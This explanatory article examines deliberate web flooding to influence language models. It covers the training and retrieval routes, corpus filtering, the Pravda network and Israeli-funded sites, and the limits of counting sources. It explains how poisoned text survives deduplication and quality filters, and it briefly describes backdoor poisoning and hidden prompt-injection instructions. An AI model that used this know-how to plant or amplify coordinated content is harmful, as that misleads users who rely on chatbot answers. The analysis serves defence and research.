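# Deliberate flooding of the web to shape what language models learn

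## How text on the web reaches a language model's answers

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian state media and allied sources in many languages. Gizmodo reported that NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, counted more than 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024 and found that seven of ten leading chatbots cited some of them. Hardly any people read the sites; one of the English-language ones averaged 955 visitors a month, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* (2025).

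Flooding means publishing many coordinated pages that pass for independent sources, in order to change the output of systems that gather web text. These pages can reach a chatbot's answers in two ways. On the training route, their text enters the training corpus, the text a model learns from, and changes the model itself. On the retrieval route, the chatbot finds the pages through a web search while composing an answer, and the model does not change. News reports often confuse the two routes, although they work differently and call for different remedies.

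### Pretraining

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, the weights. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of learning, a developer runs the model over trillions of tokens of existing text. At each position the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the training procedure then shifts the weights slightly, so that the token which really came next would have had a higher one. In symbols, the procedure tries to lower the loss

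$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. Nothing in the formula refers to truth, or to who wrote the text. A model comes to complete "the capital of France is" with "Paris" because a great many documents do.

A simple example shows why volume matters. Suppose a corpus contains 100 passages that open with the same words about a certain bridge, and 90 of them then call it safe while 10 call it unsafe. The model's loss is lowest when it gives "safe" a probability of 0.9. If one author adds 200 more such passages, all calling the bridge unsafe, the best prediction for "safe" falls to 90 in 300, or 0.3, without any new inspection of the bridge.

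A real model's probabilities for the next token depend on everything that comes before it, including the style of the document, so a claim that occurs in only one kind of text may stay tied to that kind of text. But repeating a sample in training does make it easier to extract from the model afterwards, which *FictionalQA* (2025) calls the most widely corroborated result in the literature on memorization. Larger models need fewer repetitions. How much of a passage the model reproduces also depends on how much of it the user supplies as a prompt, as *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

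### From web page to training corpus

Suppose an article on a site with few visitors claims that a bridge is unsafe. Before the article can affect a model's weights, it has to be found by a crawler, a program that downloads pages and follows their links. Many developers rely on Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2008 and gives its archives away. Common Crawl cites a Mozilla Foundation study in which at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 had trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's data. A new archive appears about once a month, and the one for October 2026 contains 2.16 billion pages by Common Crawl's count. Large developers also run their own crawlers.

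Common Crawl's archive is a sample of the web and seldom holds an entire site. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the crawler finds pages through links and sitemaps, which are lists of pages that site owners publish for crawlers, and that it obeys robots.txt, the file in which an owner states what crawlers may visit. The crawler decides what to fetch first partly by a measure called harmonic centrality. For a site $x$, this is the sum of $1/d(y,x)$ over all other sites $y$, where $d(y,x)$ is the number of links on the shortest path from $y$ to $x$. A site scores high if many other sites can reach it through a few links, regardless of how many people read it.

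The crawler saves the raw HTML, the code that the site's server sends, and does not run the scripts in it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, contrast this with crawlers that open each page in a browser and let the scripts finish. If the site loads its articles by script, Common Crawl stores the page without the text of the bridge article.

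Developers mostly keep secret what they do with a page after that. The Allen Institute for AI, however, released the data and code for every stage of its Olmo 3 family of models. As described in *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started with 104 Common Crawl archives reaching to the end of 2024. They extracted the main text of each page, discarded leftover HTML, and then cut the collection down as follows.

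| Stage | What it removes | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Leftover HTML code | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based filters | Pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, very short or very long pages, pages full of symbols or internal repetition, text not in English | 38.8 billion |
| Exact deduplication | Word-for-word copies | 12.8 billion |
| Near-duplicate removal | Copies that differ only slightly, for instance in a header or footer | 9.8 billion |
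| Repeated-passage removal | Long strings that recur across the collection | 9.7 billion |

The deduplication rows matter most to a flooder. Deduplication reduces fifty identical copies of the bridge article to one, and it also removes most of the copies published under different mastheads. Fifty articles that make the same claim in different words can remain, because these steps compare wording.

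The team then sorted the surviving pages into 24 topics and gave each page a quality score. The score came from a small classifier trained to distinguish helpful explanations and chatbot conversations from ordinary web text, so it measured how closely a page resembled that kind of writing and did not check facts. The scores determined how often a page would appear in training. In Ettinger and colleagues' example, the bottom 40% of a topic drops out and the top 5% appears seven times. A well-written planted article could therefore appear several times. Of the 9.97 billion documents in the full pool, which also included academic papers and code, only 3.87 billion contributed anything to the final mix.

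Other developers arrange the steps differently, and one may well keep a page that another drops. The pipeline in *CuraWeb* (2026) first removes exact copies, which reduces 184.9 billion raw documents to 41.4 billion. It then applies a blocklist of web addresses, which leaves 39.1 billion for further selection. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes much the same stages, plus a classifier for sensitive content and two quality filters made from language models.

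Graf and colleagues write the whole passage as a product of probabilities:

$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured, injectable})$

The first of the three factors is the chance that a page accepts text from an outsider who plants comments on other people's pages. Someone who owns the site can set it to 1. Crawler operators and model developers control the other two factors, which are the chances that a crawler captures the page and that curation keeps it. In a hypothetical example, if a crawler captures one page in ten and curation keeps one captured page in twenty, then one page in 200 gets through, and a million pages yield 5,000. This is the reason to publish in bulk, though the calculation holds only to the extent that the pages differ enough to pass as separate documents.

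### Training and post-training

Developers then pretrain the model on the finished mix. For the larger Olmo 3 model, this took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors. That time included midtraining, a shorter stage in which the team trained the model on a smaller selection of text meant to improve its mathematics, coding and question answering. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If the text is a question about the bridge, the model may continue with an answer or with more questions about bridges.

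Post-training turns the pretrained model into one that answers questions. Developers train it on example conversations, then on pairs of better and worse replies, and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that meet some standard, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem. For Olmo 3, this took about nine days. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining and seldom addresses a specific claim, such as one about a particular bridge, but it does change how the model expresses what is in its weights. The same association might lead the model to state flatly that the bridge is unsafe, to say that some sources call it unsafe, or to decline to judge. Planted text that has influenced the weights may therefore be hard to detect in the finished chatbot, or may affect only its answers to certain questions.

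### Answers written from a search

Retrieval skips all of this. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes how it works. The model either answers a question directly or requests a search. The search system runs the query and adds the text of the results to the context window, which holds the text the model is currently working from. In newer versions, the model can write a short program to filter the results before they enter the context window. The model may search again before writing a reply with links to its sources. A question about a single fact usually takes one to three searches, while a comparison can take ten or more. The result is a retrieval-augmented answer, and producing it does not change the model's weights.

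Google describes nearly identical steps for its Gemini models. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT typically rewrites the user's question into one or more targeted queries, and may send narrower ones after the first results come back. A planted page therefore has to match one of ChatGPT's queries rather than the user's original wording.

The two routes also differ in scale. The bridge article is a negligible part of a corpus of six trillion tokens, but if it is one of five pages that a search returns, it makes up a fifth of what the chatbot has just looked up. A flooder who targets search needs to get a page into that short list, and the size of the rest of the web matters only because other pages compete for the same places.

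Whether a false claim reaches an answer through training or through search depends partly on the question. Anthropic says Claude searches when a request concerns recent events, current prices, or facts about people and organizations that may have changed, and answers directly when it concerns established facts or basic science. A false story about yesterday's explosion will therefore mostly reach answers through search, while a false version of long-settled history has to be learned in training, unless the user asks for a search. A model may also find search results that contradict what it learned in training. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), which claim prevails depends on the model and the surrounding text.

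### How the routes differ in practice

A page can appear in a model's answers through retrieval as soon as a search index lists it. Text takes months or longer to reach answers through training. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* appeared in April 2026 and used Common Crawl data up to October 2025, while the web text in Olmo 3 was almost a year old when its makers described the model. Someone who floods the web with text about an election next month therefore cannot expect to influence answers through training before the vote.

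Training is the slower route, but its effects last longer. A retrieved page influences answers only while it stays online and ranks well, and the search must find it again in each new conversation. Text in the weights remains for as long as people use the model. It can also outlast the website, because developers reuse old archives. *CuraWeb* draws on crawls from 2013 to 2024, so an article that its publisher deleted years ago may still enter a model trained next year.

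A reader can often see where a retrieved claim came from. Anthropic's search tool always attaches citations, and ChatGPT may do so, though OpenAI warns that they can be incomplete, outdated or wrong. A claim that comes from the model's weights has no such record of its source. Even the developer cannot directly look up which documents produced a sentence, and outsiders can search the training data of only the few models, such as Olmo 3, whose developers have published it.

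A developer who discovers a flooding network can block its domains from search results, and Anthropic's search tool accepts a list of domains to block. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, says the only fix for a model's weights is a full and very expensive retraining. This slightly overstates the problem, since further post-training might suppress a particular false claim, and a developer who cleans the corpus can leave the text out of the next model. But neither is as quick or as certain as blocking a domain, and both require someone to know what to look for.

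Developers officially use separate crawlers for training and search. OpenAI's GPTBot collects text that may be used for training, while OAI-SearchBot collects pages for search, and a site owner can admit either without the other. If a site admits both, though, OpenAI may use a single visit for both purposes. Anthropic also has separate crawlers for training and search, plus another program that fetches pages when a user's question calls for them. Someone flooding the web to influence language models has every reason to admit all of these programs.

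### What a citation to a planted page proves

A citation to a planted page shows that the chatbot's search system found the page, but not that the page was in the model's training corpus. A model trained on a clean corpus would cite the same page if the same search returned it. This distinction is often missing from accounts of the Pravda network. Gizmodo wrote that the network's articles had been incorporated into the ten largest AI models, and the Alliance for Securing Democracy, in *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, described them as entering the training data of major chatbots. An audit of answers and citations cannot establish either claim.

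To test whether a model learned a claim in training, an investigator can switch search off and see whether the claim still appears, or give a base model the opening sentence of an article and check whether it continues with the rest, as DFRLab did. A page's presence in Common Crawl is weaker evidence, because each developer filters the archive before training. Even if a model repeats a Pravda article with search switched off, it may have learned the text from another site, because the Pravda network mostly republishes material from Russian state media and friendly bloggers.

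## What counts as flooding, and what does not

The Pravda network republishes other outlets' articles, and so does any newspaper that prints a news agency's reports. Only the network is a candidate for flooding, so copying alone cannot be the test. Nor can falsehood, because someone could flood the web with true statements. A set of web pages counts as flooding if it meets four conditions:

1. Number: there are many items, and they appear to come from many sources.
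2. Common control: one party decides what the items claim.
3. Concealment: that party hides the common origin, so that someone who reads one item cannot tell that the others come from the same place.
4. Aim: the party wants to change what a machine that gathers web text will say.

No fixed number of pages counts as flooding. Three may be enough if a chatbot reads five search results, but they are negligible in a corpus of billions. The number of apparent sources matters more than the number of pages, since a thousand articles on one site look like the work of one busy publisher.

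Common control does not require fake people. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes "cyborg propaganda", in which a campaign's app sends real supporters AI-written posts, each in the supporter's own style, to publish under their own names. The paper argues that the deception lies in hiding the central direction, which makes the posts look independent. Similarly, a website with a real owner can be part of a flood if somebody else secretly supplies its text. Cyborg propaganda itself usually lacks the aim of shaping what language models learn, because it addresses people on social networks, although its posts may end up in training data.

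CyberScoop's *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (2026) describes a coordinated network of fake local news sites across 14 US states that may meet all four conditions. Researchers believe its operators want chatbots to favor certain candidates, though outsiders have to infer that aim, as they usually do.

### The origin of "LLM grooming"

The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, coined the term "LLM grooming" on 26 February 2025 (LLM stands for large language model). Its report *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) traced 182 domains and subdomains of the Pravda network, which made up 97 distinct sites. The researchers counted the articles on ten of these sites over 48 hours, found an average of 213 per site, and used this to estimate that the network publishes more than 3.6 million articles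 a year. NewsGuard and others seem to have taken their figure of 3.6 million from this estimate. One Serbian-language site supplied over half of the articles in the sample. The researchers think the estimate is too low because the sample missed some of the busiest sites.

The American Sunlight Project inferred the aim from how the sites work. They had no search function, poor formatting and unreliable scrolling, which suggested that human readers were not the main audience. The network also dated from February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, and French government investigators had found that its operators optimized the sites for search engines. The project offered two further explanations, either of which could be true alongside the first. The operators may want to saturate the web so that people and reference works pick up their material, or they may want people to see the same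 claim in several places, since repetition makes a claim more believable.

This evidence is circumstantial. Cheap automated sites are often unpleasant to use, whoever they are for, and search optimization also brings in human readers. The researchers found identical English text on many of the sites, and such repetition adds little to a training corpus if the developer removes duplicates. The Decoder quotes John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, who told a conference that more diverse information has more influence on AI training. His remark shows that the idea was circulating in Russia, but not what the network's operators intended. DFRLab wrote in April 2026 that the network was "almost certainly" meant to shape models' responses, but the American Sunlight Project's original "may have been" fits the published evidence better.

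The connection between the sites in this case is also only partly concealed. Most are subdomains of news-pravda.com, so readers can see from the address bar that they belong together. A program that treats every subdomain as a separate publisher would not detect the connection.

Hidden common control is a better criterion for flooding than those the American Sunlight Project used, because investigators can look for it in domain registrations, shared servers and repeated text. The Project distinguished LLM grooming from search optimization by its "malign intent", but people disagree about which political aims are malign. It also distinguished grooming from data poisoning by its being more covert, though data poisoning is usually covert too.

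### Neighboring practices

Journalists often call flooding "AI poisoning" or "LLM poisoning", which can be confused with the technical term "data poisoning". Data poisoning means placing text in training data to change the trained model's behavior, and flooding that targets training data is one form of it. Another form is backdoor poisoning, in which the attacker plants a behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger phrase is present. If the trigger is rare enough, almost nothing else in the corpus competes with the planted text, so the attacker does not need sources that appear independent. A flooder usually has to compete with everything else people have written on the subject.

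Prompt injection means hiding instructions in a page, such as an instruction to recommend a certain hotel, written in white text on a white background for a chatbot to read. A single page can be enough. The model errs by following instructions from someone it has no reason to obey, whereas a model that repeats a flooder's claim may be responding correctly to bad evidence.

Ordinary search optimization doesn't count as flooding because it doesn't hide who is behind it, and it often doesn't use many sites either. Dustin Lloyd, a candidate for Missouri's legislature, found that chatbots gave voters little information about him, so he posted questions and answers about himself on his campaign website. According to The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026), the chatbots' answers later linked his personal history to his policies. He wanted to influence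 what chatbots said, but he used one site with his name on it. Companies do much the same through generative engine optimization, also called generative search optimization.

Open propaganda has a known publisher, such as Russia's state outlets RT and TASS, so readers can discount it accordingly. If a covert network republishes an RT article on twenty sites under different names, the text is the same but readers no longer know how many sources there are. Innocent copying, such as a newspaper's use of a credited agency report, has a common origin but no hidden controller. A blogger who reposts a planted story in good faith is also copying innocently, though the repost may well help the flooder.

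### Volunteers who edit Wikipedia

The Pro-Animal Wikipedians are a loose group of volunteers who add sourced material on animal welfare to Wikipedia articles about fast-food chains, politicians and related subjects. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) uses three methods to estimate the influence on language models of 125 of the group's edits, made on 115 pages.

The first method, TrackStar, compares the change that a document would make to a model's weights with the change that would help the model answer a particular question. The document scores high if the two changes point in similar directions. The researchers applied TrackStar to a model with eight billion weights, using 36 of the group's passages and 36 other passages from the same articles. The group's passages made up 68% of the top five places for questions about animal welfare. They made up 52% for other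 questions about the same companies and people, which is about the share expected by chance.

The second method, MAGIC, works backwards through a training run to estimate how much worse the model would do on a question if a given document had been missing. The researchers trained a smaller model further on 118 of the group's passages and 118 random Wikipedia passages. In all five runs, each with the passages in a different order, the ten most influential passages for animal-welfare questions came from the group. Edits with concrete, dated details, such as a supermarket's promise about cage-free eggs by 2027, tended to rank highest, while brief statements of a politician's position did not.

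Finally, they trained one copy of the small model on the group's passages and another on the random ones. They then measured perplexity, or how badly a model predicts a text, on animal-welfare text. It was 8.4 for the copy trained on the group's passages, 12.4 for the copy trained on the random ones, and 11.9 for the original model.

None of this shows that the edits changed how any chatbot in use answers. Brazilek and colleagues measured how well models predict text, not what they say in conversation, and they accept that animal-welfare text by other writers might have had the same influence. Half of the documents in their MAGIC runs came from the group, a far larger share than in any real corpus. In their abstract, they describe the animal-welfare text in the last test as held out from training, but in their method section they describe testing the models on the same two sets of passages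 used to train them. Some of the improvement may therefore be memorization.

The campaign does not count as flooding because it lacks concealment. The edits all appear in Wikipedia, where public page histories record which account made each change, so they do not pose as 115 independent sources. It is also doubtful that such a loose group is under common control. The group may now aim to influence AI, since one of the study's three authors belongs to it and the paper recommends editing Wikipedia for that purpose. Putting the same sentences on 115 websites under invented names would have been flooding, but quite possibly less effective, because developers often give Wikipedia more weight than ordinary web pages.

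### A declared contract to influence chatbots

The US Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political work for foreign governments to register with the Justice Department and file their contracts. Clock Tower X, a firm run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered on 18 September 2025. Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches and ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the firm's contract, on behalf of Israel and through the advertising group Havas, was worth $6 million and ran to the end of that year. Drop Site's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) quotes a clause in which the firm agreed to provide "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". GPT is the type of model behind ChatGPT. Public documents rarely state this aim.

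Drop Site values the contract at $46.5 million, but that is not the price of the websites. In June, Clock Tower X (2026) filed an update that lists seven monthly payments of $4.5 million, all for "Digital Advertising". The update describes the purpose as a campaign against antisemitism and does not mention chatbots.

The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* identified at least 11 sites, each with its own identity, including a law blog and two fact-checking sites. According to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026), Parscale's team built a mock AI platform to test whether it would draw on their pages, and found that it favored solid sources, a factual tone and tight organization.

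The Clock Tower X sites meet the tests of number, common control and aim. They do not meet the test of concealment, at least formally, because every site states that Clock Tower X distributes the material on behalf of the State of Israel. The firm also files copies with the U.S. Department of Justice, which received ten batches on 2 June 2026 alone. Parscale told the Washington Examiner that these filings show his commitment to transparency.

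But a person who asks a chatbot a question may never see the site. When Drop Site asked five chatbots for the latest news from one of the sites, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini passed on the disclosure, while Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot did not. The disclosure could also be lost before training, if the software that extracts a page's main text discards the footer. When the disclosure is lost, the effect on someone who reads only the answer is the same as that of flooding. How often the sites influence answers is less clear. Perplexity listed one of them as its top source when Drop Site asked about military cooperation with Israel, but tests by Axios and the Washington Examiner produced no citations of the sites.

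How one identifies the controller matters in a related case. In August 2026 Piro, another contractor for Israel, launched the "Hanover Institute", which looks like an American think tank and has a small disclaimer at the bottom of the page. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the institute published over 100 articles in its first days. Piro's filed agreement states no aim concerning AI, but the firm advertises content built for the way language models judge credibility. The institute alone is a single source, but a chatbot that cites it together with one of Parscale's fact-checking sites will seem to have two independent sources, even though Israel paid for both.

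### Junk for scrapers

Some website owners retaliate against AI companies' crawlers that take their pages without consent. Nepenthes, a free program released in 2025, traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages and can fill them with nonsense text. Its users may only want to waste the crawlers' time, or they may hope to damage models trained on that text.

Site owners who hope to damage a language model do want, in a broad sense, to change what it says. But they are not under common control. A thousand owners with the same grievance are still independent of one another, so they have no common origin to conceal.

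Babble also affects a model differently. The planted passages about the bridge worked because they all followed the same words with "unsafe". The same number of pages of babble would barely change what the model predicts about the bridge, though enough babble might make the model worse in general. Babble is easier to filter out than fluent prose. The protest would become flooding if one supplier secretly gave all the owners the same plausible falsehood to publish.

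### A state press with other readers in mind

China's state press was printing the same official line in many commonly controlled outlets long before chatbots existed. Concealment varies, since some outlets announce their ownership and some reprints do not name their source. The aim of shaping what language models learn is missing if the editors are thinking only of human readers.

The missing aim makes no difference to a model trained on these articles, because training does not depend on why someone wrote a text. Likewise, if the Pravda network's operators only wanted to reach people, they were not flooding in the strict sense, but their pages would have the same effect on any model trained on them.

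### Whether intent matters to the harm

A page has the same effect on a model whatever the intent behind it. Concealing who runs the page increases the harm, because it takes away a reason to doubt the claims. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) argues that a chatbot can cite a hostile state's site without harm if it names the source clearly and puts the claims in context. That is hard to do when the site's owner is hidden.

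Over time, though, intent affects which pages exist. A publisher who wants to influence models can test what the models pick up, as Parscale's team did, and rewrite whatever fails. If a developer starts filtering out near-identical articles, a flooder has a reason to paraphrase them, while a state newspaper that has never thought about chatbots will keep publishing as before. Evidence of intent therefore helps predict whether a defense will last.

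Intent matters more for assigning blame. Accusing someone of manipulating AI systems requires evidence of what they were trying to do, and for the Pravda network that evidence is still indirect. A developer who finds that fifty sites have one hidden owner can treat them as a single source without such evidence.

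## Sybil attacks, and why counting sources fails

If fifty websites report that a bridge is unsafe, most people will take the claim more seriously than if only one did. That is sensible as long as the fifty are separate. Computer scientists met the same problem in peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers store files or do calculations for one another without a central server. Any of these computers may be faulty or hostile, so a user gives the same task to several and expects most to do it properly. In a Sybil attack, named after *Sybil*, a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities, one party joins the network under many names. A user who picks five helpers may then have given the task to the same party five times.

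### One party, many identities

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur distinguishes entities from identities. An entity is an actual participant, such as a computer and its owner, and an identity is the name or cryptographic key under which it appears. Other participants see only identities. To learn whether two identities belong to different entities, they can ask a trusted authority, run their own tests, or rely on other participants to vouch for newcomers.

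A test for fake identities has to demand something that one entity could not do alone. For instance, a user might send every identity a different puzzle that takes an ordinary computer a minute to solve, and accept only those that answer within the minute. An attacker with one ordinary computer can then pass as only one participant, though an attacker with 100 times the computing power of the weakest permitted machine can pass as 100. The user also has to test everyone at the same time, because otherwise a single machine could pass the tests one after another under any number of names.

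Vouching has similar weaknesses. Suppose the user accepts any newcomer for whom ten accepted identities vouch. An attacker who gets ten identities through the tests can have them vouch for as many fakes as he likes. Even an attacker with one weak machine can get several identities accepted if honest participants run their tests at different times, because he can show a different identity to each group of ten. With 1,000 honest participants, he can get 100 identities accepted.

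Douceur concludes that a network without a central authority can prevent Sybil attacks only if all participants have nearly the same resources, they all check all identities at the same time, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of dishonest participants. He considers these conditions unrealistic for any large network. His model otherwise favors the defenders, since it assumes that every message arrives and encryption always works, which makes the negative result stronger.

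The result concerns prevention, so it doesn't rule out detecting an attack later or finding a partial defense that is good enough. For example, if each attacker can pass as ten participants, a network that can cope with 30% dishonest identities can still cope with 3% dishonest entities.

Douceur also points out that some networks depend implicitly on an authority. A network that identifies computers by their internet addresses relies on whoever allocates the addresses, and ultimately on ICANN, the organization that coordinates them. If the method of allocation changes, the network may lose its protection even if its software hasn't changed.

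### The classic defenses, applied to websites

More than twenty years later, *A Survey of Recent Advancements in Secure Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2025) still treats Sybil attacks as an active research topic. Most defenses rely on certification, making identities harder to create, or links of trust between participants.

ICANN also coordinates domain names, so websites already have a central authority of a kind. It ensures that each domain name is unique, but one owner can hold many names. Certification against flooding would have to tie each site to a verified person or company. Owners could still have several sites, as long as the certificates showed which sites belong to the same owner. A government could still set up shell companies or pay people to lend their names. Dissidents who publish anonymously would have to identify themselves or go uncertified, and a state that ran both a flood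 and a certification office could certify its own front organizations.

Owners already pay an annual fee for each domain, and a higher fee would make flooding more expensive. A recurring fee is better than a single test at registration, because the owner of a thousand sites has to keep paying for all of them. But the number of sites still grows with the budget. If a believable site cost $1,000 a year to run, a blogger might manage one, while the $6 million in Clock Tower X's first reported contract would pay for 6,000 for a year. A fee high enough to prevent that would close most honest sites first. A domain fee also doesn't apply to subdomains, which an owner can create for nothing, as the Pravda network did.

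SybilGuard, one of the schemes covered in Yu's *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks* (2011), treats a social network as a graph in which each line joins two people who trust each other. An attacker can invent any number of people and join them to one another, but he must win an honest person's trust to join a fake to that person. Only a few lines therefore connect the fakes to the rest of the graph. Genuine social networks rarely contain a large group with so few connections to everyone else, so SybilGuard can limit the number of fakes based on how many honest people the attacker has fooled.

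The nearest equivalent on the web is the hyperlink, which search engines have long used for ranking. It is a poorer sign of trust than friendship, because a newspaper may link to a fake site to expose it, and some site owners sell links. A new, honest site with few links to it also looks much like a fake one. Even for social networks, the editor who introduced Yu's survey thought researchers needed to understand the graphs better before they could prove how often such schemes would miss fakes or flag real people as fake.

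Even if all of these defenses worked perfectly, a reader could still overestimate the evidence, because separate people can rely on the same source.

### Separate jurors, shared evidence

Fifty newspapers with fifty different owners could all report that a bridge is unsafe, relying on one engineer's report. If the engineer made a mistake, all fifty would be wrong, even though there is no Sybil attack. The engineer's report is the evidence root, the original observation or document that the other reports rely on.

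The best-known mathematical argument for trusting numbers dates from 1785 and comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. A group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each member has the same probability $p$ of being right, which is greater than one half, and whether one member is right is independent of whether the others are. For an odd number $n$ of voters, the majority is then right with probability

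$P_n = \sum_{k>n/2} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$

This probability rises with $n$ and approaches 1. If $p$ is 0.7, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters, 92% with eleven, and more than 99.99% with 101. Independent voters tend to make their mistakes on different occasions, so a majority of them are seldom wrong at once.

Independence is a stronger condition than it may seem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot stops jurors from influencing one another's votes but does not make the votes independent, because the jurors have heard the same witnesses and may share the same prejudices. If one juror is wrong, it becomes more likely that a witness lied, and therefore that the other jurors are wrong too.

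The jurors' remaining errors may well be independent, as the theorem requires, if we look only at cases that are alike in this respect, such as those in which a witness lies convincingly. But in those cases the jurors are wrong more often than right, so adding jurors makes a wrong verdict more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a tension between independence and competence. The tension is a particular problem with flooding because the flooder chooses the question. Websites may be right about most bridges but mostly wrong about the one a campaign has picked.

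Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, rebuild the theorem for this situation. In Condorcet's version, the facts affect each vote directly. In theirs, the facts affect the evidence and the evidence affects the votes:

$X \to E \to (V_1, \ldots, V_n)$

Here $X$ is whether the defendant is guilty, $E$ is the evidence, and the $V_i$ are the votes. Each juror interprets the evidence separately, and is more likely than not to interpret it as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to agree with the ideal observer. But even an ideal observer can be wrong, for example if the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the scene of the crime. The probability of a correct verdict therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, and extra jurors cannot raise it above that.

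For example, suppose that guilt and innocence are initially equally likely, and that the evidence points the right way in 90% of cases of either kind. Even a unanimous jury then never justifies more than 90% confidence that the defendant is guilty. A court that requires 95% could not convict even if ten million jurors all voted guilty. Earlier models had allowed for jurors who follow an opinion leader or belong to a faction. In those models, a large enough jury still approached certainty, though more slowly, as long as the votes were not too strongly correlated. In Dietrich and List's model, confidence stays below certainty however large the jury is.

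Their jurors are honest and their evidence misleads only by accident, whereas in a flood one party may have produced both the evidence and the votes.

### When another report adds nothing

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, carries the idea of a Sybil over from identities to evidence. Let $\Theta$ be the fact in question, $R$ the reports that someone already has, and $Z$ a new report. The new report is an epistemic Sybil if

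$I(\Theta; Z \mid R) = 0$

The quantity on the left, called conditional mutual information, measures how much one would learn about $\Theta$ from $Z$, on average, after taking $R$ into account. The definition doesn't depend on the new report's wording, its author's identity, or intent. A newspaper that openly reprints an agency story adds an epistemic Sybil for anyone who has already read the story, but the reprint is good evidence for someone who hasn't.

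The difficulty is to recognize such reports. Suppose that the bridge is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and that each of two websites is right about such things with probability 0.7. Both report that it is unsafe. If the second site simply copied the first, there is only one report, and a reader should be 70% confident. If the two worked independently, they would both report "unsafe" with probability 0.49 if the bridge is unsafe and 0.09 if it is safe. The right level of confidence is then

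$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2+0.3^2} = \frac{0.49}{0.58} \approx 0.845$

The reader sees the same two reports in either case. A rule that uses only the reports must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one. The best compromise is about 0.772, which is 0.072 from each correct answer. Bara's theorem generalizes this to any accuracy between 0.5 and 1. Knowing how accurate the sites are does not help, and neither does choosing the answer partly at random.

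Outside knowledge helps. A reader who puts the chance of copying at 50% should be about 75% confident. This is closer to 70% than to 84.5% because copies always agree and independent reports sometimes don't, so agreement is slight evidence of copying. But the figure depends on the reader's estimate of how common copying is, and a flooder benefits if that estimate is too low.

Reports can also be partly independent. Two journalists who read the same inspection report may notice different things, so the second article may add something to the first. Bara models this by giving each report an error that it shares with the others, which comes from the root, and an error of its own. If $\rho$ is the shared error's part of the total variance, then $m$ reports contain as much information as

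$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+\rho(m-1)}$

independent reports. For 150 sites and a $\rho$ of 0.9, this is $150/(1+0.9\times149)$, or about 1.1. Two reports with nothing in common would be worth more than all 150 sites together.

| Shared part of the error, $\rho$ | Value of 5 reports | Value of 150 reports | Upper limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 150 | none |
| 0.01 | 4.8 | 60 | 100 |
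| 0.1 | 3.6 | 9.4 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Even a small shared error matters a great deal when there are many reports. At a $\rho$ of 0.1, the last 145 of the 150 sites add less information than six independent reports would. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula for people whose answers resemble each other. The formula is exact only if the errors are normally distributed and every pair of reports is equally correlated. The value of 0.9 is an illustration rather than a measurement of any real network.

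For a flood, 1.1 may well be too high. The formula assumes that the root is an honest, if imprecise, observation. If a campaign would have called the bridge unsafe whatever its condition, the campaign's articles are no evidence about whether the bridge is safe, however many there are.

### Many readings of one memo

Bara also measured what happens when someone overlooks a common root. He had a small language model read short memos about the revenue of fictional companies. Each memo gave one segment's revenue directly, a second's as a percentage of the first, and a third's as growth over an earlier figure, so the model had to calculate the total. The total in the memo differed from the company's true revenue by a random amount. A statistical formula then combined the model's estimates into a 95% interval, which is supposed to contain the true revenue 95% of the time.

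Across 300 fictional companies, an interval based on a single estimate contained the true revenue 94.0% of the time. An interval based on 32 estimates from the same memo, calculated as if they were independent, was much narrower and contained the true revenue only 26.3% of the time. With a formula that allowed for the shared memo, that rate never fell below 85.0%.

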